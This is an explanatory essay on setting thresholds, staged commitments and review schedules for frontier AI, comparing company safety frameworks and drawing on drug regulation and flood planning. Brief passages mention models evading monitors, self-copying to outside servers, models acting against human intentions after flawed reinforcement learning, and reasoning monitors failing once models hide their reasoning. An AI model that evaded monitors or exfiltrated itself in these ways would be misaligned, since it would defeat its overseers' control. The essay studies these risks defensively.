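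Kaplan raised that possibility too, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. He thinks a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

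Kaplan also warned that developers could easily make the loss figure worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example, though a real company would choose a subtler method. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can cause the same problem without anyone intending it. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one developer's tokenizer produces 125 tokens and the other's produces 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.63. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to a limit based on unadjusted loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They are right, since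 developers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Ivanov used figures that do not depend on the tokenizer.

The choice of test text is harder to settle. Each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the loss curves. A shared test would need text that no model had seen, so somebody independent would have to collect new text for every round.

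The proposal's defenders say these objections mostly apply to a cruder rule than the one Pachocki suggested. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and OpenAI staff said they were not yet making a specific proposal. Mowshowitz also quotes two METR employees who favour the idea. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around, and Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains, which a compute threshold misses. Even Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, provided nobody deliberately sabotages it.

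That proviso matters a great deal, since a binding limit would give a company a reason to sabotage the figure. But the defenders have a good answer to the table of scores. A limit that applied whenever either the loss or the finished model's capability score crossed its threshold would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. It would also make gaming the loss less worthwhile, because the company would have to hold down the capability score too.

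Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, raises a broader objection that the "either" rule does not resolve. Stein-Perlman argues that limits on models let research continue, so better training methods accumulate while a limit is in place, and progress could jump when a company lifts the limit or a rival steals the methods. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power available for AI development.

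### Capability indices and incident counts

Kaplan wants developers to track the general capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability index measures the first. Testers apply it after all the training is done, so it captures gains that loss doesn't reflect.

Anthropic adapted its index from the public one run by the research group Epoch AI, but added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders can learn little from a developer's score of 149 on a private index unless they can see the other models' scores on it.

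The index and the loss can also show different rates of progress. OpenAI's loss figures broke from their earlier trend in 2026, while two capability indices did not. METR researchers hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of written reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone confirms this, honest observers could disagree about whether progress sped up that year.

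Neither number identifies a particular danger. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. An index has the same limitation, because a model might gain five points by getting better at mathematics or at breaking into computers. A sensible use for such a score is to decide when to run more specific tests.

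Incident counts lag because they record harm that has already happened. Their other main weakness is that they depend on people reporting incidents. For example, if AI systems cause 100 incidents one year and users report 10% of them, the official count is 10. If the systems cause 50 incidents the next year but a new hotline raises the reporting rate to 40%, the count doubles to 20 even though the number of incidents halved. A threshold based on that count would penalise the country for improving its reporting.

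For severe risks, a better threshold is a single event of a defined kind, such as a model copying itself to an outside server without permission. Organisations can also count near misses, which may come early enough to be useful. Incidents also help to check the other indicators. If serious incidents keep coming from models that scored below an indicator's threshold, the threshold is too high or the indicator is wrong.

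### Describing the dangerous capability

Some developers and policy researchers prefer to start by identifying dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), calls such a capability a tripwire. If a model has it, the developer must have strong safeguards in place, or delay development or release until they are ready.

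Karnofsky looks for abilities that meet four conditions. There must be a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm. The possible damage must be very large, meaning a non-trivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The ability should be one that might appear fairly soon. The safeguards should also be difficult to build, because a developer can adopt an easy one as soon as the risk looks possible.

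The damage condition rules out more than one might expect. AI could be very useful for fraud, but after the first incidents banks would invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI. Karnofsky therefore asks how much damage would remain after society had responded. Six candidates survive:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
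- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically improving such a state's cyber operations
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself

People can disagree about what words such as "dramatically" mean, so Karnofsky proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For the non-expert weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

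Such a test would be slow and expensive, but it helps testers design cheaper ones. If passing the limit eval requires troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure, a model that cannot troubleshoot will not pass. A model that can troubleshoot may still fail at every other stage, so success on the cheaper test does not show that it would pass the limit eval. Easy tests can therefore clear weak models, but they become uninformative as models improve. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, where conditions differ from a controlled test. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability, since no practical test remains that could show otherwise.

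This approach comes closest to tracking the harm, but it depends on somebody having imagined that harm first. Pachocki hoped that loss would help with the harms nobody had imagined. The analysis behind the approach is also thin. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2024 that no in-depth public report yet supported the threat behind any of the six tripwires, and that companies had published their own tripwires without explaining how they chose them.

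A description also needs a fixed point of comparison. An early version of Anthropic's policy measured added risk against "today's baseline" of search engines and textbooks. That baseline can drift as AI becomes an ordinary tool. Suppose each of five successive models raises an amateur's chance of building a weapon by 4 percentage points over the previous model. Each increase looks modest when measured against the previous model, but together the five models add 20 points.

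Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers models that let a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The policy's notes give "hundreds" as an example of a small number, and explain that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Two evaluators could still disagree about a particular model, but they would be making the same comparison.

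### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The same policy sets a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic applies it only to AI research for now, partly because that field is easier to assess than others and partly because speeding it up could bring on every other danger sooner. A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

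One test is substitution, which is met when the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. This test is fairly clear but likely to be met late. Models that could do everything except choose which experiments to run would fail it, even though research might already be moving much faster.

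The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in the overall capability of AI. The rate must be double both what it would otherwise expect and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

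In Anthropic's example of the doubling, compute grows threefold and efficiency improves threefold in a normal year, giving developers 9 times the effective compute. Doubling the rate means making two normal years' progress in one year. Because growth compounds, effective compute would then increase 9 × 9, or 81 times. Simply doubling 9 would give 18, which is only about 1.3 normal years' progress.

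In this example, AI has to do more than double the pace of efficiency gains to meet the test. AI researchers can find better algorithms, but they cannot quickly build more chip factories. If compute still grows threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold to reach 81, which is three normal years of efficiency gains. If AI only doubles the pace of efficiency gains, from threefold a year to ninefold, effective compute grows 27-fold. That is one and a half normal years of growth, so the test is not met. Anthropic itself warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

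The threshold does not specify how to measure overall capability, and the result could depend on which measure is used. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 would easily pass a doubling test, but an index with no break in its trend would fail it.

The baseline matters just as much. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, notes that progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited the OpenAI speed-up to automated research, because AI agents were not yet good enough. It coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause but came later. If so, Anthropic's baseline should include the faster period, and only a further doubling would meet the test. If automation was responsible, the baseline should stop before late 2025,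 and the speed-up might already meet the test. Anthropic therefore has to work out much of what caused the speed-up before it can measure the rate.

More direct evidence would help show whether automation caused a speed-up. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. A sharp rise in AI's share of the work just before a speed-up would make automation a more plausible cause, while a sudden increase in compute would suggest another cause. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards. A natural candidate would be a year and a half of normal progress in one year, since that is what a doubling of efficiency gains would produce in Anthropic's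 example.

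## Drafting staged commitments

A threshold is of little use until someone has decided what to do when it is reached. A staged commitment is a promise to take a particular step only if, or as soon as, a stated condition is met. Such a commitment can easily sound firm without binding anyone.

### The parts of a usable commitment

Suppose an AI company promises to "take strong precautions if our models become dangerous at hacking." A year later, a new model finds a serious flaw in banking software during a test. The sales team has customers waiting, while the security team wants another month. Both teams can claim to be keeping the promise, so it doesn't settle the argument. The table shows how to fix this invented commitment part by part.

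| Part | What the vague version leaves open | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How good at hacking is "dangerous"? | A model can break into a well-defended company network without an expert guiding it. |
| Evidence | Who tests this, and what counts as success? | An outside firm builds ten practice networks. The condition holds if the model breaks into two or more, or if the firm cannot complete the test. |
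| Response | Which precautions? | Only vetted security professionals may use the model, and an outside team must have spent 200 hours failing to get round that restriction. |
| Deadline | By when? | Before anyone outside the test team uses the model. |
| Person responsible | Who has to do it? | The head of security puts the precautions in place. The head of safety decides whether they are good enough. |
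| If the response is not ready | What happens in the meantime? | The model stays with the test team, and the company does not start training a more capable one. |
| Exceptions | Who may set the promise aside? | Only the board, in writing, for at most 60 days, publishing its reasons within two weeks. |

The most important words in the table may be "or if the firm cannot complete the test". Without them, the firm would benefit from testing slowly or badly, because it could keep releasing models until someone proved they were dangerous.

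The commitment names posts instead of teams because companies reorganise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute in which the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, while OpenAI maintained that the team still existed. A careful drafter would also state who takes over the duty if the company abolishes the post.

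Exceptions need a procedure because a case will eventually arise that the drafters did not foresee. Without one, managers will make the exception informally and nobody will record it. The 60-day limit forces the board to reconsider the question.

Real commitments often have only some of these parts. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the company's next frontier model by six weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That wording includes a date and a response but doesn't define satisfactory progress.

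### If-then commitments

Karnofsky made the general case for staged commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, if a model reaches a specified "tripwire" capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before going further.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The commitment applies if a model's advice could give a malicious person with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that terrorists are very unlikely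 to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not even store the model.

The argument for making the promise early is that people can agree on it even if they disagree about the danger. In an example with invented figures, safeguards cost $100 million, testing costs $2 million, and an unprotected dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm, which the safeguards would prevent. One director thinks there is a 50% chance that the dangerous ability will appear, and another thinks the chance is 2%. The sceptical director will not vote to spend $100 million on safeguards now to prevent an expected $20 million of harm. But by the same director's estimate, a promise to build them only if tests find the ability has an expected cost of $4 million, with $2 million for testing and $2 million for the 2% chance of needing the safeguards. Both directors can vote for that promise, and if the ability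 never appears, the company pays only for the tests.

This works less well if safeguards take a long time to build. Suppose $30 million of the work has to begin before anyone knows whether the ability will appear. The sceptic's expected cost rises to about $33 million, and the agreement fails. Adding an earlier stage can fix this. The company could promise to begin the $30 million of work only when a model passes an easier test. If the sceptic thinks this has a 10% chance of happening, the expected cost is $6.4 million, again well below $20 million.

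Karnofsky adds that these commitments give evaluators a specific question to answer and give companies a reason to hire security staff before they are needed. They also let companies try out rules that governments might later adopt. They suit dangers that a developer can prevent at an identifiable moment, but are a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents.

### Late recognition, unknown remedies and competition

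A promise can fail because nobody notices in time that its condition has been met. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which depends on a doubling in the rate of AI progress, is an example. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows the company's statements to investors. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. By then, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been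 crossed in July.

Better access to data might not have settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but the researchers still found several plausible interpretations of much of it.

Late recognition is a more serious problem for conditions based on the rate of progress than for those based on a single model's capabilities. A company can test a model before releasing it, but it can observe a rate of progress only after the progress has happened. Because Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling that the company only expects, its November decision could rest partly on forecasts for future models. Forecasts can trigger a response sooner, but outsiders cannot easily check them, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private.

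Drafters may also be unable to know the right response in advance. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which safeguards future models will need, and it has found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Drafters can avoid much of this problem by promising a result instead of a method. A commitment such as "An outside team must fail to get round the restriction" still makes sense after the company has replaced all its security software. However, somebody has to judge whether the result has been achieved, and Anthropic expects developers to differ widely over what counts as good enough.

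The company can promise not to release a model until it has found an adequate safeguard, even if no one yet knows what that safeguard will be. Such a promise could turn out to be very expensive, which is why competition is the hardest of the three problems.

A company that pays for safeguards may fall behind rivals that do not. The costs are considerable even without a pause in development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its long-standing unconditional promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

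Karnofsky anticipated this in 2024 and suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable, but a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to exaggerate its rivals' progress. An escape clause therefore needs the same parts as the commitment, including evidence, a decision-maker and an expiry date.

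Drafting can limit the damage from competition but cannot remove it. A company can make its less burdensome promises unconditional, such as testing its models and publishing the results, and let only burdensome delays depend on what rivals do. To go further, it needs its rivals to be bound too. Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough, and the companies now largely agree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers and government measures to change their incentives.

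### Drug trials and gene-drive mosquitoes

Drug regulation is the best-known system of staged permission. In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. Phase 1 typically tests safety and dosage on 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 tests the drug on roughly 300 to 3,000. After each phase, the company decides whether to continue, but it cannot sell the drug until it has produced evidence that the FDA judges sufficient. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get beyond phase 1, about a third of those get beyond phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the rest get beyond phase 3.

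Since 1992, the FDA has also let companies start selling drugs for serious illnesses earlier, through accelerated approval. For example, a company may sell a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, on condition that it then runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. Companies have a mixed record of completing these trials. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those had passed a planned completion date.

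In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 approved uses of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved. Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, so at least nine received regular approval without showing that benefit. Most companies eventually meet their obligation, but often late, and the regulator sometimes accepts less than the original condition seemed to require.

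Removing a failed drug can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but Makena stayed on the market until 2023. Congress changed the law in 2022 so that the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The change makes sense because a company has much more reason to start a trial while it still needs the FDA's approval.

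Gene-drive mosquitoes call for more caution at the start. A gene drive is a genetic change that more than half of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use one to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) sets out four phases:

1. Researchers study the mosquitoes in laboratories and indoor cages.
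2. They run confined trials, for example in large outdoor cages or at isolated sites.
3. They make open releases in stages and measure the effect on mosquitoes and disease.
4. After wider use begins, they monitor safety and effectiveness over the long term.

A project moves to the next stage when it has met safety and effectiveness criteria that its organisers set beforehand, and when regulators and the affected communities have agreed. Governments can also withdraw permission, as Burkina Faso's did in August 2025 when it suspended the work of Target Malaria, a research project that had just released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. No one had yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, so there was no record of how well developers keep their promises after such a release.

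Doctors can stop prescribing a drug, but nobody can reliably recall a gene drive once it has begun to spread, so much more of the evidence has to come before its first open release. AI models differ in a similar way. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it later, but anyone who has downloaded published weights can keep them and remove the safeguards. A commitment that relies on monitoring after release may therefore be adequate for a company-run model but not for one with published weights.

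AI developers have begun to divide their work into stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during use by staff, and protection against misuse once the public has access. OpenAI reviews a model before each new stage. This resembles drug trials, except that the company itself gives the final permission.

### How the three company frameworks compare

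The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current in December 2026.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Four described capabilities or uses | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research, among others |
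| Evidence | An overall case in a risk report, with no fixed list of tests | Capability tests, which an internal advisory group reviews | Tests with alert levels set below the dangerous level |
| Response | A company plan, plus stronger recommendations for the industry | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Recommended security levels and a written safety argument |
| Deadline | Target dates in a separate roadmap | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | Before general release |
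| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, on the group's advice | An internal governance body |
| If the response is not ready | A promise to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | No release at High; no further development at Critical until standards exist | No general release until the body accepts the safety argument |
| Exceptions | The board may change the policy after consulting a trust | Leadership may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them, but must announce it | Some measures depend on wide adoption by the industry |

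OpenAI's framework has the clearest link between a condition and a halt, but Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it after a model called Astra neared the Critical threshold for hacking, the framework's highest level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the threshold and described the stronger safeguards it required. Rewriting the framework at that point could improve the rules, since nobody had applied the top level before, but it also lets a company write the conditions for a product it already wants to sell.

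OpenAI has since proposed requiring evidence earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company says it aspires to turn these documents into "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use. At the end of September, it was still writing the framework.

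According to Karnofsky, Google DeepMind decided case by case in 2024 which safeguards went with which capability level. The company has since added recommended security levels for those capability levels to its framework. None of the three companies lets an outsider decide whether a condition has been met.

### Anthropic's table, roadmap and competitor commitments

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a three-column table. The first column describes a dangerous capability or use, the second gives the company's own plan, and the third recommends what every frontier developer should do. Anthropic promises to carry out its own plan whatever its rivals do, but does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

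For models that could help someone with a basic science degree make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own commitments are close to the industry standard. Anthropic will maintain its existing safeguards, including automatic filters and controls against theft. It expects to meet the industry standard continuously but does not guarantee this.

The columns differ more for automated AI research. The industry recommendation is that companies make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not steal or misuse the model, that the company's own chief executive could not misuse it, and that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and publish reports. These tasks are useful, but a company could finish all of them and still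 be unable to make the argument. Anthropic's firm promises fall furthest short of its own recommendations at this threshold, which it treats as a gateway to the other dangers.

The deadlines are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself against. In May 2026, Anthropic said that AI might automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. It aimed to have comprehensive records of AI development by 1 January 2027 and a broad improvement in security by 1 July 2027. But Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold on 10 November 2026, before either date. A fixed deadline can easily fall after the danger it was meant to address. If each goal had been due on its fixed date or when the threshold was met, whichever came first, the gap would have been clear at once.

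The roadmap has a fair record so far. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects from May to September 2026 to work on more urgent security improvements. After finishing a report on data retention, it decided not to set a new goal on the subject and announced this within its self-imposed six-week deadline. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a clearer success, on a goal that worked well as a commitment because it named the comparison in advance. The company had promised to develop an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would match or outperform the outsiders it pays to look for them. It compared the two and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

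Still, Anthropic assesses its own work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the greater transparency but points to the reliance on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. That preference is sound, provided the more honest commitments still require the company to do something difficult.

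Most of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
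- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protection.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The promises to delay therefore apply when Anthropic has a clear lead or when everyone in the field is careful, but not in a close race where a competitor is careless or where Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

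The second condition is demanding, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Anthropic has four careful competitors with highly capable models, and an 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, the promise to delay would not apply, even though all four competitors were careful.

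Anthropic does keep some checks for these cases. It says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the three scenarios do not cover. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers impose anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve. The policy could go further by treating missing evidence as the hacking commitment does. Anthropic could promise a fixed delay whenever it cannot tell how careful its competitors are, and use the time to ask them for the evidence.

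## Scheduling reviews and setting safety margins

A well-drafted commitment still fails if nobody checks whether its condition has been met until the danger has arrived. An organisation therefore has to decide when to check and how far below the danger level to raise the alarm.

### What can set off a review

The table lists the common review triggers, which are dates or events that require an organisation to reopen its plan, and how each tends to fail.

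| Trigger | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Review the thresholds every six months | The review runs late, or the technology changes just after it |
| Event | Review after any serious incident | Nobody notices the event, or the event is the disaster itself |
| Expiry clause | The rule lapses after three years unless legislators renew it | Legislators renew it without looking, or let it lapse with no replacement ready |
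| Continuous monitoring | Software checks for misuse every day | Data pile up and nobody has to decide anything |

Reviews on fixed dates are hard to skip unnoticed because everyone knows when they are due. But the interval between them stays the same even when the technology starts changing faster.

American air safety relies on an event trigger. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes how the National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to go to any civil air crash. Congress made the board independent after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974, amid charges that the manufacturer and the aviation regulator had resisted the board's earlier recommendations. The drawback of a crash trigger is that an aircraft has to crash first. The board reduces this problem by also studying near misses. A crash trigger suits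 aviation mainly because one crash, however terrible, leaves time to fix the other aircraft.

An expiry clause doesn't always force a review or a new law. The main law behind the American computer export controls expired in August 2001, but presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers, and Congress didn't replace the law until 2018.

When continuous monitoring fails, the failure is harder to notice. The FDA has long collected reports of side effects from drugs already on sale, but to file one, a busy doctor must suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment and do the paperwork. Even good data may go unused. The US road safety agency produced a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but the staff McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used the studies to adjust a rule.

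It is sensible to set a date for the next review and hold it earlier if specified events occur. The fixed date helps catch changes that nobody noticed, while the event triggers let reviewers respond sooner to urgent ones. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends this combination to public bodies that use AI, with quarterly or half-yearly reviews and "if-then" triggers in between, but does not test how well it works.

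### Planned adaptation in American regulation

McCray and colleagues studied how often American regulators practise planned adaptation, which means building revision into a rule from the start. They collected 32 federal initiatives that were supposed to reconsider existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. To qualify, an initiative needed a prior commitment to revisit the policy and a systematic way of producing new evidence for the review.

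Five of the 32 initiatives qualified: the programmes for air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Over half of the others were excluded at an earlier stage, because the researchers could not confirm that agencies had carried them out or because they had not changed anything substantial. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. A few others changed rules without gathering evidence, and several gathered evidence but left the rules as they were.

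"Five in 32" is a rough figure, because the search was informal and may have missed reviews that outsiders cannot trace. It is still a poor result, given that presidents of both parties (Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton) had told agencies to re-examine their existing rules.

Agencies have good reasons to be reluctant about planned adaptation. A rule that everyone expects to change is harder to enforce, reversing a rule looks weak, and re-examining old rules takes money from writing new ones. Perhaps for these reasons, outsiders generally imposed planned adaptation where it took hold. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide whether to change the rule.

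The air-quality programme is the most developed of the five. In 1977, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years, starting in 1980. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and an outside committee checks their summary before policy officials consider whether to recommend a new standard.

By 2009, the EPA had repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. But it had completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer interval might have been adequate, given how slowly the science moves. Even if so, the deadline was useful because missing it gave opponents grounds to sue. Nobody has a comparable right when an AI company is late with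 a review it promised voluntarily.

The reviews also replaced a bad indicator, which the export-control officials failed to do for years. The EPA first measured soot and dust by the total quantity of particles in the air. When studies linked illness most strongly to the smaller particles, it switched to measuring those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress had helped by paying for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. A scheduled review gives researchers a reason to produce evidence, because they know somebody will have to read it.

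Funding matters as much as the schedule. Scientists used to review the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. After losing their core funding in 1995, they could review them only when enough sponsors agreed to pay.

### Adaptive pathways

Planners who use adaptive pathways work out alternatives in advance, in case a review finds that a measure is about to stop working. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) draw the options like a metro map. Each line is a measure, such as a higher flood wall, and ends at a "tipping point", the conditions under which the measure no longer meets its goal. Interchanges show which other measures are still available from there.

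In an example map, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and planners can then switch to one of four measures. Measures A and D would work for the next century in every scenario. Measure B would last only about five more years before planners had to switch again. Measure C would last the century in all scenarios but one. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route. With that comparison, a government might reasonably choose C to save money now and watch for signs of the scenario in which it would need replacing.

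The date of a tipping point, which Haasnoot and colleagues call a "sell-by date", depends on how fast conditions change, so they estimate it by running many simulated futures. A rough estimate, such as 50 years with a range of 40 to 60, is enough to tell which decisions can wait.

There is less evidence that the method works than its popularity suggests. The 2013 paper demonstrates it with a plan for the Rhine delta and acknowledges that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works.

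An AI company could draw a similar map for its safeguards. For example, software that reads a model's written reasoning would reach its tipping point when models could do dangerous work without writing their reasoning down. The company would then need another safeguard, such as tighter limits on what the model can access. The dates would be much harder to estimate than in flood planning, but the map would at least show any safeguard that had no replacement.

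### London's plan for the Thames

London has one of the best-known plans of this kind. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, works with 330 kilometres of other defences to protect 1.42 million people. After the floods of 1953, engineers took 30 years to plan and build the barrier and the improvements around it, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). With lead times that long, officials must order a replacement before the water becomes dangerous.

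The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, first published its plan for the Thames estuary in 2012. The *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014) keeps four long-term options open: improve the existing barrier, add places to store floodwater, build a new barrier downstream, or build a barrier that has locks and can close much more often. The agency rejected a single huge investment at the start because it would be expensive, damage the environment and possibly prove unnecessary if the risk grew more slowly than expected.

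The agency tracks ten indicators, which range from sea level and the condition of the flood walls to public attitudes towards flooding. Three thresholds matter most for the timing of the work. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists them, with water levels measured from Britain's standard reference height:

- **Upstream walls:** builders must raise them before the barrier has to close more than 50 times a year on average.
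- **Downstream walls:** builders must raise them before the water level that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend, near the river's mouth.
- **The barrier:** its improvement or replacement must be ready before the equivalent level at the barrier exceeds 6.5 metres.

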